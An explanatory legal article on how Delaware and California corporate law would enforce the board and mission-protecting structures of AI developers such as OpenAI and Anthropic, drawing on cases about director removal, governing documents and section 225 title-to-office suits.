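# Legal enforceability of governance structures at AI developers

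## Board seats, legal forms and governing documents

Some companies that develop advanced AI have built a public mission into their legal structure. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answers to a charity. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public benefit alongside investors' returns, and a separate trust chooses most of those directors. Whether these arrangements are enforceable depends on what a court would do if someone broke the rules about who sits on the board, or if two groups each claimed to be the board. The answer lies mostly in the corporate law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, and partly in California law, because both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

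A stated mission takes effect only if someone acts on it, for example by holding back a risky product or dismissing a chief executive who ignores the mission. In a corporation, the board makes those decisions, so the people who designed these structures focused mostly on the power to appoint and remove directors.

### Directors and officers

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the corporation's business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Stockholders usually elect the directors but do not run the company. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, cites Aronson v. Lewis, a 1984 Delaware decision later overruled on other points, for this principle.

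Directors act as a group, and one director alone has no general power to bind the company. The board acts by a majority vote of the directors present, provided there is a quorum, which is ordinarily a majority of the whole board. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of those four can decide. The bylaws can usually lower the quorum to a third of the board, in which case three of the seven can meet and two can decide. A board can also act in writing without a meeting if every director consents. Because so few votes can decide a matter, a dispute over a single seat can cast doubt on everything the board does afterwards.

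Officers, such as the chief executive officer (CEO) and the president, run the company day to day. The bylaws or the board determine how they are chosen. If the bylaws have no rule for filling a vacancy, the board fills it. In a company with shares, stockholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove them, with or without a reason. In most companies, the people who can remove officers are different from those who can remove directors.

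One person often holds both a board seat and an executive position, and can lose one and keep the other. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, it also removed Greg Brockman as board chair, but the company kept him as president (Fan and Nguyen 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Brockman quit the same day. Altman returned as CEO five days after his dismissal and rejoined the board only later. OpenAI also lets some people attend board meetings without being directors. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its own board in 2026, it made him a non-voting observer at the for-profit company. Such an observer can take part in discussions but has no vote that could be disputed.

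The difference between the posts also limits those who control the board. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) summarises a 2015 case in which a majority stockholder tried to appoint officers directly. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, refused to allow it because the board chooses officers unless the statute or the charter gives that power to someone else. Anthropic's trust is in a similar position. It can elect and remove most of the directors, but the prospectus gives it no power to dismiss the CEO, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trust would first have to change the directors, and the new ones would then decide whether to dismiss the CEO.

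### Fiduciary duty

Directors are fiduciaries, which means they hold power over other people's affairs and must use it for those people's benefit. They have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors of an ordinary company owe both duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Courts defer to the business decisions of directors who meet these duties, so a judge will not normally consider whether firing a particular CEO was wise.

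That deference applies to how directors use their seats. Whether they validly hold those seats is a separate question, which lawyers call title to office, and even a careful and loyal director may have been wrongly elected.

### The legal forms

A nonstock corporation is a corporation that cannot issue shares. The Delaware Code classes it as nonprofit if no member has a right to share in its profits or receive its assets, and as charitable if it also has the federal tax exemption for charities. OpenAI's parent is a charity of this kind. A nonstock corporation has no stockholders to elect its board, so the statute puts members in their place and lets the corporation's own documents determine who the members are and what they vote on. Many charities never name any members, in which case the statute treats whoever has the right to vote for the board as the members. Where sitting directors choose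 their successors, the directors are therefore the only members.

Directors of a charity owe their duties to the corporation and its charitable purpose. In Oberly v. Kirby (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that courts measure those duties by the standards they developed for business corporations. A LegalTech News commentary on the OpenAI crisis notes this point and doubts that OpenAI's board could lawfully have put "all of humanity" ahead of the subsidiary's investors and employees. That doubt seems too strong. The investors held a stake in the subsidiary but none in the charity, and the court in Oberly also wrote that those who control a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals.

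A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose stockholders elect its directors, as in any other company. Under the Delaware Code, its board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. This obligation is limited because the statute gives neither those affected people nor the public that is supposed to benefit a claim against a director. A director's balancing decision also satisfies the duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, free of personal interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the company's for-profit arm as required to advance its stated mission. The statute alone requires the board only to balance that mission with the other interests, so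 any stronger duty has to come from the company's charter.

A purpose trust is a kind of trust, not a corporation. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue them if they misuse it. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Delaware's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows such a trust if its purpose is attainable, and a person appointed by the trust's terms may enforce it. An earlier version, the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), also let the Court of Chancery appoint an enforcer if no one was left to serve.

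The trust's agreement determines who chooses the trustees. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the trust's original 2023 design, which they drafted as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The company picked the first trustees, and sitting trustees then appoint their successors for one-year terms after consulting the company. The trustees owe their duties to the trust's purpose, which matches the company's, and must use their powers so that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. The company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough, but the general public cannot.

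### Where the rules are written

Delaware's corporation law has some rules that no company can change, such as the requirement that every director be a human being. Many other rules are defaults that apply only if the company has not chosen something else, and these open with words such as "unless the certificate of incorporation otherwise provides". PBCs follow the same statute plus a short chapter of their own. Most of the statute also applies to nonstock corporations, with "members" read in place of "stockholders".

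Founders create a company by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. The charter sets the company's purpose and classes of stock, and a public benefit corporation (PBC) must name its public benefit there. The charter can also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Anthropic's trust gets its power this way, through Class T stock. A charter can also give some of the board's powers to someone else, and a nonstock corporation has especially wide freedom to set up its management differently.

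Bylaws set the company's working rules, such as how to call a meeting, how many directors there are, and how officers are chosen. The company does not have to file them with the state, so outsiders may never see a private company's bylaws. They can cover almost any part of the company's affairs but must be consistent with the statute and the charter. Stockholders or members with voting rights can amend them, and the board can too if the charter allows it. In a dispute over board seats, whoever can amend the bylaws may be able to change the size of the board or how it fills vacancies.

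Private agreements can also set governance terms. Stockholders can contract with one another about how they will vote, a company can make promises to an investor or a founder, and a trust has its trust agreement. Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear suits over voting agreements as well as over charters and bylaws. How far a contract may restrict a board has been disputed. In a 2024 opinion, the court considered a founder's right to approve many of a company's significant transactions in advance. It thought such a term might well be valid in a commercial contract, but held that in a governance agreement it broke the rule that the board manages the company. Delaware's legislature amended the statute later that year to give companies more room for such agreements, so the opinion is better read as history than as the current rule.

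### Delaware law and California's part in it

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among a company, its directors, its officers and its stockholders, even if the company is based in another state. The US Supreme Court explained in Edgar v. MITE Corp. (1982) that a company could otherwise face conflicting demands from several states. The election and removal of directors are central to the doctrine. Anthropic is based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs how its directors are elected and removed.

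The internal affairs doctrine determines which state's law applies, but not which court hears the case. A California judge can decide a case under Delaware law, but a Delaware company's charter or bylaws may require stockholders to bring claims about its internal affairs only in Delaware.

A California statute applies some of the state's rules, including those on electing and removing directors, to out-of-state companies that do most of their business in California and have mostly Californian stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply the statute to a Delaware company in VantagePoint v. Examen (2005). The statute also exempts nonprofits and companies listed on the main stock exchanges, so it does not cover OpenAI's parent or Anthropic.

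California's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, does supervise charities that do business or hold charitable property in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. This supervision covers the use of assets given for a charitable purpose, and the internal affairs doctrine does not displace it. In practice, overseeing a charity's assets can also involve its governance. Fortune (2025) reported that former OpenAI employees and charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's planned restructuring. OpenAI completed a revised version in October 2025, only after nearly a year of talks with both offices. California could not use its own corporate law to choose the charity's directors, but its attorney general could press for conditions on how they govern.

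### The main developers

The October 2025 restructuring left OpenAI with a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, overseeing a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints every Group director and can replace them at any time, though Not For Private Gain's *November Update* says the documents give the Foundation the sole right to appoint directors but only a shared right to remove them.

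Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its trust appoints four of seven directors and its co-founders effectively control the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The co-founders' influence comes from a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

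xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, no longer has a comparable structure. It started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped that status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported from state records. The change was quiet enough that Fortune was still listing xAI among the PBCs a year later. Musk's rocket company then acquired xAI's parent in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which put Musk's expected share of the votes at about 82%. SpaceX went public in June and is now in merger talks with Tesla, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted.

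| Entity | Form in late 2026 | Who chooses the directors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Delaware nonstock charity | Its sitting directors | LegalTech News for the form |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware PBC, privately held | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, PBC | Delaware PBC, listed on Nasdaq | The trust (four seats); stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of votes (three seats) | NPR, Anthropic |
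| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation; a Nevada benefit corporation until May 2024 | SpaceX's stockholders, with Musk in control | SpaceX, MediaPost |

If Anthropic's trust removed a director who called the removal invalid and kept attending meetings, the dispute would raise the questions of whether a court can review the removal, who may sue, and which document controls if the charter, the bylaws and the trust agreement conflict. The question of which document controls has to come first, because a judge cannot tell whether a removal broke the rules without knowing which rules applied. The director and the trust each have an obvious stake in the dispute, but a member of the public who fears for the mission may lack standing, the legal right to bring that claim.

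## Whether statute or company documents decide who is a director

Delaware law ranks the statute first, then a company's charter, then its bylaws, then private agreements. If two of them conflict over who is a director, a court follows the higher one on that point.

This order of precedence comes from a few provisions of the Delaware General Corporation Law. Section 121(b) makes every corporation subject to the statute's restrictions. Section 102(b)(1) lets a charter contain almost any rule about the company's management and the powers of its directors and stockholders, unless the rule is "contrary to the laws of this State". Section 109(b) gives bylaws a similarly wide scope, but they must be consistent with both the law and the charter. Under section 122(18), added in 2024, a company's contract with its stockholders is unenforceable to the extent that it contradicts the charter.

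If a charter fixes the board at seven directors, a later bylaw cannot raise the number to nine, because Section 141(b) lets the bylaws set the number only if the charter has not done so. Even if the stockholders elected nine people under the bylaw, the company would still have seven seats, and anyone with standing could challenge a decision that depended on the two extra votes.

### Rules that the documents can change

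The document that can change one of the statute's default rules on directors depends on the rule. The table lists the main defaults alongside the fixed rules for a corporation with shares, from section 141 in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*.

| Subject | Rule in section 141 | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can serve | Human beings only | Nothing |
| Number of directors | At least one | The bylaws set the number, unless the charter does |
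| Other qualifications | None | Charter or bylaws |
| Quorum | A majority of all directors | Charter or bylaws can raise it; bylaws can lower it to a third unless the charter prevents this |
| Board decisions | A majority of the directors present | Charter or bylaws can require more votes |
| Votes per director | One each | Charter only |
| Staggered terms | None | Charter, an initial bylaw, or a bylaw that the stockholders adopt |
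| Removal by stockholders | A majority of the shares, with or without cause | Only the exceptions in section 141(k) |

A company can change some of these defaults in only one direction. A bylaw could require five votes on a seven-member board before the company sells a major asset, but it could not let two directors outvote three. Validity can also depend on the document, since a clause that gives a founder two votes on the board is valid in the charter but not in the bylaws. Even a board with power to amend the bylaws cannot give its own members staggered terms without a stockholder vote. This protects stockholders, because directors with staggered terms are harder for them to remove.

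Under Section 141(b), a director also stays in office until a successor takes the seat or the director resigns or is removed. If a company misses its annual election, its existing directors therefore remain on the board and can keep voting after their one-year terms end.

Section 141(k) covers only directors, so it does not conflict with a rule like OpenAI's, which requires two-thirds of the board to agree before dismissing a chief executive.

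### Removing a director under section 141(k)

Delaware's corporation statute had no rule about removing directors until 1967, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Roven v. Cotter* (1988). Section 141(k) now allows the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in an election of directors to remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause.

Removing a director requires a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, including those whose holders don't take part. If a company has 100 million voting shares and the holders of 60 million take part, removal still needs more than 50 million votes in favour, so a bare majority of the 60 million is not enough.

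The statute makes an exception for classified boards, whose directors serve staggered terms. Stockholders can remove these directors only for cause, unless the charter allows removal without cause. On a board with three classes, only a third of the seats come up for election each year, so a new majority stockholder normally needs two annual elections to take control. Removal without cause would let that stockholder take control without waiting for those elections, which would defeat the purpose of staggered terms.

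Section 141(k) makes another exception for companies with cumulative voting, a system that helps minority stockholders win board seats. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and a stockholder can give all of them to one candidate. If a company has 800 shares and seven seats, a group holding 101 shares can give 707 votes to one person. The other 699 shares carry 4,893 votes, or 699 for each of seven rival candidates, so the minority is sure of one seat. Without the exception, the majority could remove that director the next day. Under it, a majority that wants to remove only part of the board cannot remove a director without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that director.

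When the charter gives one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause. If a class with a single share elects four of seven directors, the holder of that share can remove any of those four without cause, even if other investors own nearly all of the company's value. This rule covers the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects through Class T stock.

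The provision applies only if the right to elect is in the charter, so it does not help an investor who has only a contractual right to nominate someone. It also refers only to removal without cause. Read literally, it leaves the general rule in place for removal with cause, so the stockholders as a whole could vote out a class's director for serious misconduct.

Section 141(k) gives directors no power to remove each other, and Delaware courts have treated that omission as deliberate. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* describes Kurtz v. Holbrook (2010), in which the Court of Chancery struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk a board. Cutting a board to fewer seats than it has sitting directors removes at least one of them without the vote that section 141(k) requires.

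### Two clauses that failed

VAALCO Energy, an oil company, had a classified board, in which directors serve staggered terms, until its 2010 annual meeting, according to Cadwalader's *Delaware Chancery Court Invalidates Charter and Bylaw Provisions*. After that, its charter and bylaws still allowed stockholders to remove directors only for cause. In November 2015 a group of activist investors called Group 42 began collecting written consents from other stockholders to replace most of the board. The board announced that any such removal would be void, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016), and the dispute went to court.

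Vice Chancellor Laster (2015), in *In re VAALCO Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, ruled from the bench that both clauses were invalid. Section 141(k) allows removal with or without cause, with exceptions for companies that have a classified board or cumulative voting, and VAALCO had neither. A charter cannot contain a provision contrary to law, and the legislature had not allowed this protection for directors who face election every year, though Laster saw nothing wrong with it in principle. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), a law review article on the ruling, makes the general point that the removal provisions are not defaults that a charter can change.

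The company's best argument came from section 141(d), which allows a board to have "1, 2 or 3 classes". If one class was enough, VAALCO's directors could be a classified board with a single class, and the exception would cover them. Laster called this reading novel and traced the phrase to 1974 amendments, whose drafters wanted to clarify that directors elected by a special class of stock did not count as an extra class. In any case, VAALCO had not tried to create a one-class classified board. It had told its stockholders that it was declassifying the board, and Laster held it to that choice.

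About 175 other public companies may have had similar clauses. This did not sway Laster, who attributed it to "people not reading the statute". He also said that courts can normally strike an invalid clause from a charter and leave the rest in force, even if the charter doesn't provide for this. So if a company's removal clause fails, the rest of its charter stands and section 141(k) governs removal.

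In Frechter v. Zier (2017), the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to the size of the vote. The company's bylaws required the holders of two-thirds of the voting power to agree before stockholders could remove a director. This would have stopped holders of 60% from removing a director, which section 141(k) allows, so the court held the bylaw invalid. National Law Review's *Chancery Court Invalidates Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw* notes that other parts of the statute apply "unless otherwise" provided, but section 141(k) contains no such exception.

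The same two-thirds requirement might be valid in a charter. Section 102(b)(4) allows a charter to require a larger vote of the stock than the statute does "for any corporate action", and it gives bylaws no equivalent power. Frechter concerned a bylaw, so it does not decide whether a charter could impose the requirement. VAALCO's clause was invalid even though it was in the charter as well as the bylaws, but it limited the reasons for removing a director, and section 102(b)(4) covers only the number of votes.

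### Why nonstock corporations have more freedom

Delaware has no separate statute for nonstock corporations, the form that OpenAI's parent charity takes. *The 2010 Nonstock Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) describes how these organisations had long struggled to work out which stock-company rules applied to them. The legislature responded in 2010 with section 114, which lawyers call a translator. It replaces "stockholders" with "members", "the board of directors" with "the governing body", and "shares" with "memberships", or with "membership interests" where members have a right to profits or assets.

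Section 114 leaves some provisions out of this translation. A few, such as the one on cumulative voting, do not apply to nonstock corporations at all. Others, including section 141, have their own wording for nonstock corporations. Section 141(j) makes the same substitutions but applies the section "except as may be otherwise provided by the certificate of incorporation". A nonstock charter can therefore replace any part of section 141, including the removal rule on which VAALCO lost, but a bylaw alone cannot.

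The statute also lets a nonstock corporation give its members full, limited or no voting rights, and count their votes per head or on any other basis it chooses. The statute requires the corporation to have members, but having none does not invalidate its acts.

If the charter doesn't change section 141(k), the members can remove directors. A 2025 Court of Chancery decision involved a corporation that held 97 acres in Virginia for a family that had been fighting over the land for more than two decades. According to the law firm Morris James, five relatives claimed voting membership under the bylaws, joined the existing voting members in signing a written consent, and removed all nine directors. Two months later, the old directors met, rejected the new board and voted to end one sibling's membership. *Chancery Determines Proper Board Membership in § 225 Action* (2025), on the Delaware Corporate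 & Commercial Litigation Blog, reports that the court held the consent had validly removed the old board. The members' attempt to amend the charter in the same consent failed.

This freedom has limits outside section 141. In 2019 the Taipei American School Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit, amended its charter, taking the vote on bylaws away from its general members, who still voted for directors. One of them sued under section 109(a), which gives power over the bylaws to the "members entitled to vote". The foundation argued that it met this requirement because its directors could vote on the bylaws as special members. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim. The court decided only that the member had a case to argue, but the ruling suggests that a charity that lets people vote for the board cannot freely take away the other rights that come with that vote.

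### A charity that removed its bishop

Gassis v. Corkery concerned a charity that had raised over $25 million for people in Sudan. Bishop Macram Max Gassis was its chairman and public face, and for years it was named after him. The other directors fell out with him over his spending and what they saw as his belief that the charity belonged to him. At a special meeting in August 2013, six of the eight directors voted to end his time on the board the following month. Gassis voted against, and one director abstained.

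In *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* (2014), Vice Chancellor Glasscock upheld a charity board's removal of an elected director. The bylaws allowed the board to remove any elected director, with or without cause, by a vote of two-thirds of the directors in office, which meant at least six of the eight. Glasscock explained that section 141(k), as applied to a nonstock corporation, gives the power of removal to members, not directors. But the charity's charter had expressly opted out of section 141(k), as section 141(j) permits, so the bylaws could give that power to the board.

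The bishop argued that the bylaw, which covered directors "elected" to the board, did not apply to him because he held his seat under a different bylaw that named him as chairman until his "retirement or resignation". Glasscock pointed out that the charity had added the chairman bylaw in 2002, when the bishop was already a director, so it could not have given him the seat. The charity's records did not show when the board had elected him, but it must have done so at some point. The chairman bylaw also protected only his position as chairman, not his directorship. Even that protection was weak, because a simple majority of the directors could repeal the bylaw.

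A founder's seat named in the bylaws lasts only as long as the people who can amend the bylaws want it to. A charter provision would have protected the bishop better, but perhaps not for long, because the bylaws also allowed a majority of the board to amend the charter.

The case is good authority for the opt-out, although the bishop never disputed that a charity's bylaws could let directors remove one another. Glasscock therefore dealt with the point in a footnote, without having to choose between competing arguments. But the text of section 141(j) strongly supports him, and in *Gassis, et al. v. Corkery, et al* (2015) the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment for the reasons he had given.

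Glasscock also struck down a two-thirds requirement in Frechter. The two results are consistent because Frechter involved a company with shares, whose bylaw made it harder for stockholders to use a power that the statute gave them, while the Sudan charity had used its charter to opt out of that part of the statute.

### The same clause in two kinds of company

Suppose a company's documents provide that "the directors may remove a fellow director by two-thirds vote". Five of its seven directors vote to remove a colleague, who refuses to leave.

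In a public benefit corporation with shares, the colleague almost certainly remains a director, because section 141(k) applies to it as to any other stock company. If the clause is in the bylaws, it conflicts with the statute and is invalid under section 109(b). Putting it in the charter would not help much. Section 141(a) allows a charter to give the board's powers to someone else, but the power to remove directors belongs to the stockholders, and nothing in section 141(k) lets a charter share that power with the board. Earlier Chancery decisions, which Glasscock cites in the footnote, hold that directors have no authority to remove other directors. Those decisions weigh against any argument by the five that the clause only adds a second way to remove a director and leaves the stockholders' power intact. The five can ask the stockholders to remove the colleague, but until the stockholders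 do so, the colleague can attend meetings and vote.

In a nonstock charity, whether the removal is valid depends on the charter. It is valid if the charter contains the clause itself, or if the charter disapplies section 141(k) and leaves the matter to the bylaws, as the Sudan charity's charter did.

The case is harder if the two-thirds clause appears only in the charity's bylaws and not in its charter. Section 141(k) still applies, in its translated form, and gives the power of removal to a majority of the voting members. If the directors choose their own successors and the charity names no other members, the directors are the members. Four of the seven could therefore vote as members to remove the colleague, and the two-thirds clause looks like the bylaw in Frechter, an attempt to raise a threshold fixed by statute. Five votes would meet either threshold, so the removal might survive if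 a court treated the directors' vote as a vote of the members. Four votes would be enough under the statute but not under the clause. No decision discussed here resolves that conflict, but a charity can avoid it by adding one sentence to its charter.

### When a private agreement can bind a board

Investors and founders often prefer a contract to a charter provision because a contract is easier to negotiate and does not normally require a stockholder vote. The leading dispute over such contracts concerned the investment bank Moelis & Company, whose founder, Ken Moelis, signed a stockholder agreement with it when it went public. The agreement required the board to get his approval before almost any significant action, gave him control over committee membership, and in effect let him choose a majority of the directors, according to Quimbee's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis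 & Co*.

A pension fund shareholder sued nine years later. In his February 2024 opinion, Laster held that many of these terms were invalid under section 141(a) because they limited the board without a basis in the statute or the charter, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) explains. The ruling worried companies with similar agreements, and the legislature passed section 122(18) within months.

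The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's judgment on January 20, 2026, because the fund had sued too late. A void act never had legal effect, so a claim that an act is void can succeed however late it comes. A voidable act stands unless a court sets it aside, and a plaintiff who waits too long loses the right to challenge it. Laster had treated the founder's terms as void. The Supreme Court held that they were at most voidable because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026). The fund had sued six years after the usual three-year period ran out.

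The fund had argued that the agreement broke the law again each day it stayed in force. The court answered that the alleged wrong happened once, when the parties signed, and that its lasting effects did not restart the time limit for suing. The court left open later challenges to how a founder uses such rights in a particular case, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026). It never decided whether the terms complied with section 141(a), so Laster's view of that question is no longer backed by a judgment, but no higher court has rejected it.

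O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, explain that to prove a provision void, the plaintiff must show that the company had no lawful means of achieving what it does. If the company merely used the wrong document, the provision is only voidable. So if a charity's bylaw lets directors remove one another but its charter lacks the necessary provision, the bylaw is probably only voidable, since the charter could have allowed it. The same bylaw in a PBC with shares is probably void, because no document could allow it.

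Section 122(18) now governs most Moelis-type agreements. It lets a company contract with current or future stockholders in return for whatever minimum consideration the board sets. The company can agree not to take certain actions, or to take them only with a named person's approval. It can also promise that its board or individual directors will act in a particular way. Such a promise is no longer invalid because the statute normally leaves the decision to the board. If the company breaks the promise, the stockholder has the usual remedies for breach of contract.

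According to Gibson Dunn, the section covers even agreements that companies signed before it took effect on August 1, 2024, but does not affect lawsuits that were pending or finished by then. The Moelis appeal went ahead because that case was pending. Hoggatt and colleagues give a less complete account, describing the 2024 amendments as not retroactive.

The contract is still subordinate to the charter and the statute. A court will not enforce a term that contradicts the charter or that would violate Delaware law if it were in the charter. A company could validly promise an investor that the board will nominate the investor's candidate at each election. If the board is elected annually, the company could not validly promise that stockholders will remove that candidate only for cause, because VAALCO's charter could not validly say so. A contract that let two-thirds of a PBC's directors expel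 a colleague would also fail, because a charter could not validly give them that power. The section covers only contracts with stockholders in that capacity, so a company's promise to a regulator or a lender needs another legal basis.

An investor or trust that wants a secure right to fill a seat is better off holding a class of stock that the charter entitles to elect a director. Under the class rule in section 141(k), only that class can then remove the director without cause. Anthropic's trust agreement can govern how the trustees use their votes, but the charter would control if the two documents conflicted over which directors the trust may elect or remove.

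## How a court decides a disputed election or removal

Delaware has a type of lawsuit for disputes over who holds a corporate office. Under section 225(a) of the Delaware Code, the Court of Chancery can decide whether the election, appointment, removal or resignation of any director or officer was valid. It can also decide who holds a seat that two people claim, and order an election if the company has not held a valid one. The section also applies to nonstock corporations and their members, so it covers OpenAI's parent charity as well as OpenAI Group and Anthropic.

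Section 225(b) lets the court determine the result of other stockholder votes, such as a vote on a charter amendment. Section 227 lets it decide who has the right to vote particular shares. The court can also appoint a magistrate to run a new election, and it can punish directors and officers who disobey its orders. The section caps the penalty for a disobedient corporation at $5,000, a negligible sum for a large AI developer, so the possible punishment of directors and officers matters more.

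### Who can apply

Any stockholder or director can start a section 225(a) case, and the statute sets no minimum shareholding. An officer can start one only if someone contests that officer's own position. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, directors include people who claim a board seat as well as those who occupy one, and stockholders include people who own shares through an intermediary as well as those on the company's register.

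If Anthropic's trust removed a director who refused to leave, either side could therefore go to court, the trust as the holder of the Class T stock and the director as someone who claims a seat. A dismissed chief executive could also challenge the dismissal, but a finance chief who thought it invalid could do so only if they were also a director or stockholder. Employees, customers and donors cannot apply in those roles. The corporation itself cannot apply either, although section 225(b) lets it ask the court about other votes.

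### Why the case is about the office and not damages

Vice Chancellor Will (2025), in *Ghatty v. Mudili*, describes a section 225 case as in rem, meaning it settles the status of a thing, here a corporate office, rather than what one person owes another. The applicant can therefore serve the papers on the company's registered agent in Delaware. The statute treats this as service on everyone whose title is in dispute, so a director who lives in California or abroad cannot delay the case by avoiding service.

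In a case about a disputed election or removal, the court can only decide who the lawful directors and officers are. A director who wants damages, or a chief executive who wants unpaid salary, has to bring a separate claim.

The narrow scope also keeps the case short. In Box v. Box (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that section 225 offers a quick way to resolve disputes over who holds office, so that they don't immobilise the company. For example, a bank that receives instructions from two people who both claim to be treasurer may reasonably refuse to follow either.

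### From complaint to judgment

Ghatty v. Mudili shows the usual order of events. Altumind, a private Delaware company that provides back-office and IT services, had five directors, all shareholders. Three voted to remove the other two as officers: Rajesh Mudili, the co-chief executive and treasurer, and Alireza Naderi, the head of global sales. Both remained directors. In April 2025, the majority's lawyers sent the resolutions to Bank of America so that it would transfer control of the company's accounts. The next day, the other side's lawyer told the bank that the resolutions were defective.

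The three directors filed their complaint on June 3, asking the court to confirm the removals. Both sides agreed to a fast schedule, and the two officers answered on June 18.

Early in a section 225 case, the court often issues a status quo order, which limits what the company can do until the judge rules. The parties commonly negotiate its terms. The order usually lets the people in charge run the daily business but stops them from taking major steps, such as issuing shares or selling important assets, without the other side's consent or the court's permission. Without one, whoever controlled the company could, for example, sell the business before the ruling and make a later defeat meaningless. At an AI developer, the parties might disagree over whether releasing a new model was ordinary business, so a careful order would cover model releases explicitly.

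The two sides then exchange evidence. Section 225 lets the court order the company to produce books and records that relate to the disputed office, and the judge normally keeps this stage narrow. Most of the important evidence is governing documents, meeting notices, minutes and votes. The trial record in Ghatty had only 13 joint exhibits.

After one round of briefs in July, Will held a half-day trial on August 1, using only documents. The trial took place 59 days after the complaint, consistent with the estimate of 90 days or less in McNally (2017), *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case*. Will decided the case on October 21. Even this schedule would have been slow for OpenAI in November 2023, when Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. A judge might have made a status quo order in that time but could hardly have held a trial.

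The plaintiffs must prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not true. In Ghatty this burden fell on the directors who had made the removals, because they were asking for a declaration. They had no minutes of the meeting or other record from the time. If the two officers had sued first, they would have had to prove that the removals were invalid.

The court ends the case by declaring who holds the office. Will declared Mudili treasurer and co-chief executive and Naderi senior vice president of global sales, the posts they had held before the vote.

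### Why the removals at Altumind failed

Altumind's bylaws let a majority of the board remove an officer at any time, and three of the five directors had voted to do so. The bylaws also let the president call a special board meeting on three days' notice. Bhargava Ghatty, the president and other co-chief executive, had proposed the March 20 meeting a month ahead and sent an agenda on March 7. The two officers argued that the notice had to state the meeting's purpose, but the bylaw they relied on covered stockholder meetings, not board meetings. Will therefore found that the notice complied with the bylaws.

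It was still unfair. The agenda listed a review of the company's finances and possible new rules on who could sign for payments. It did not mention removing anyone, and it even proposed a bigger role and better pay for Naderi. On March 13, Naderi accused Ghatty of self-dealing and threatened to seek the company's dissolution unless Ghatty accepted a buyout that day. The majority went ahead with the meeting under the old agenda. Mudili and Naderi did not attend, and the other three voted them out of their posts.

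Under Schnell v. Chris-Craft (1971), Delaware courts can set aside an action that follows the rules but treats people inequitably. Will applied that principle here because the agenda had deprived the two men of the chance to prepare a response, consult a lawyer or try to persuade their colleagues.

The majority replied that better notice would have made no difference because they had the votes. Will rejected this, relying on an earlier Delaware Supreme Court decision, which held that all directors are entitled to fair notice however few votes they control. A board is supposed to deliberate, and a director in the minority might change someone's mind. The majority had also offered a video link, but joining remotely would not have given the two men advance notice of what the majority planned to do.

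Will held that the removals were voidable, and the majority had not validly cured them. The opinion does not bar the three directors from calling another meeting, stating its purpose honestly and voting the same way.

### The family corporation with two boards

The dispute over 97 acres in Virginia, in which relatives removed all nine directors by written consent, also reached the court under section 225. In *Rainbow Mountain, Inc. v. Begeman*, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti (2025) had to decide which group was the board. The company is a nonstock corporation whose charter limits it to charitable and similar purposes, but it never registered as tax-exempt. Fioravanti did not decide whether it was legally a charity, because that would not have affected who sat on the board.

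The case depended on whether five of the people who signed the consent were members. Before May 2017 the company had nine voting members, and only four of them signed. The other five signatures came from relatives who had just claimed membership. If their claims were valid, nine of 14 members had signed, a majority. Otherwise only four of nine had signed, and the old board would have stayed in office.

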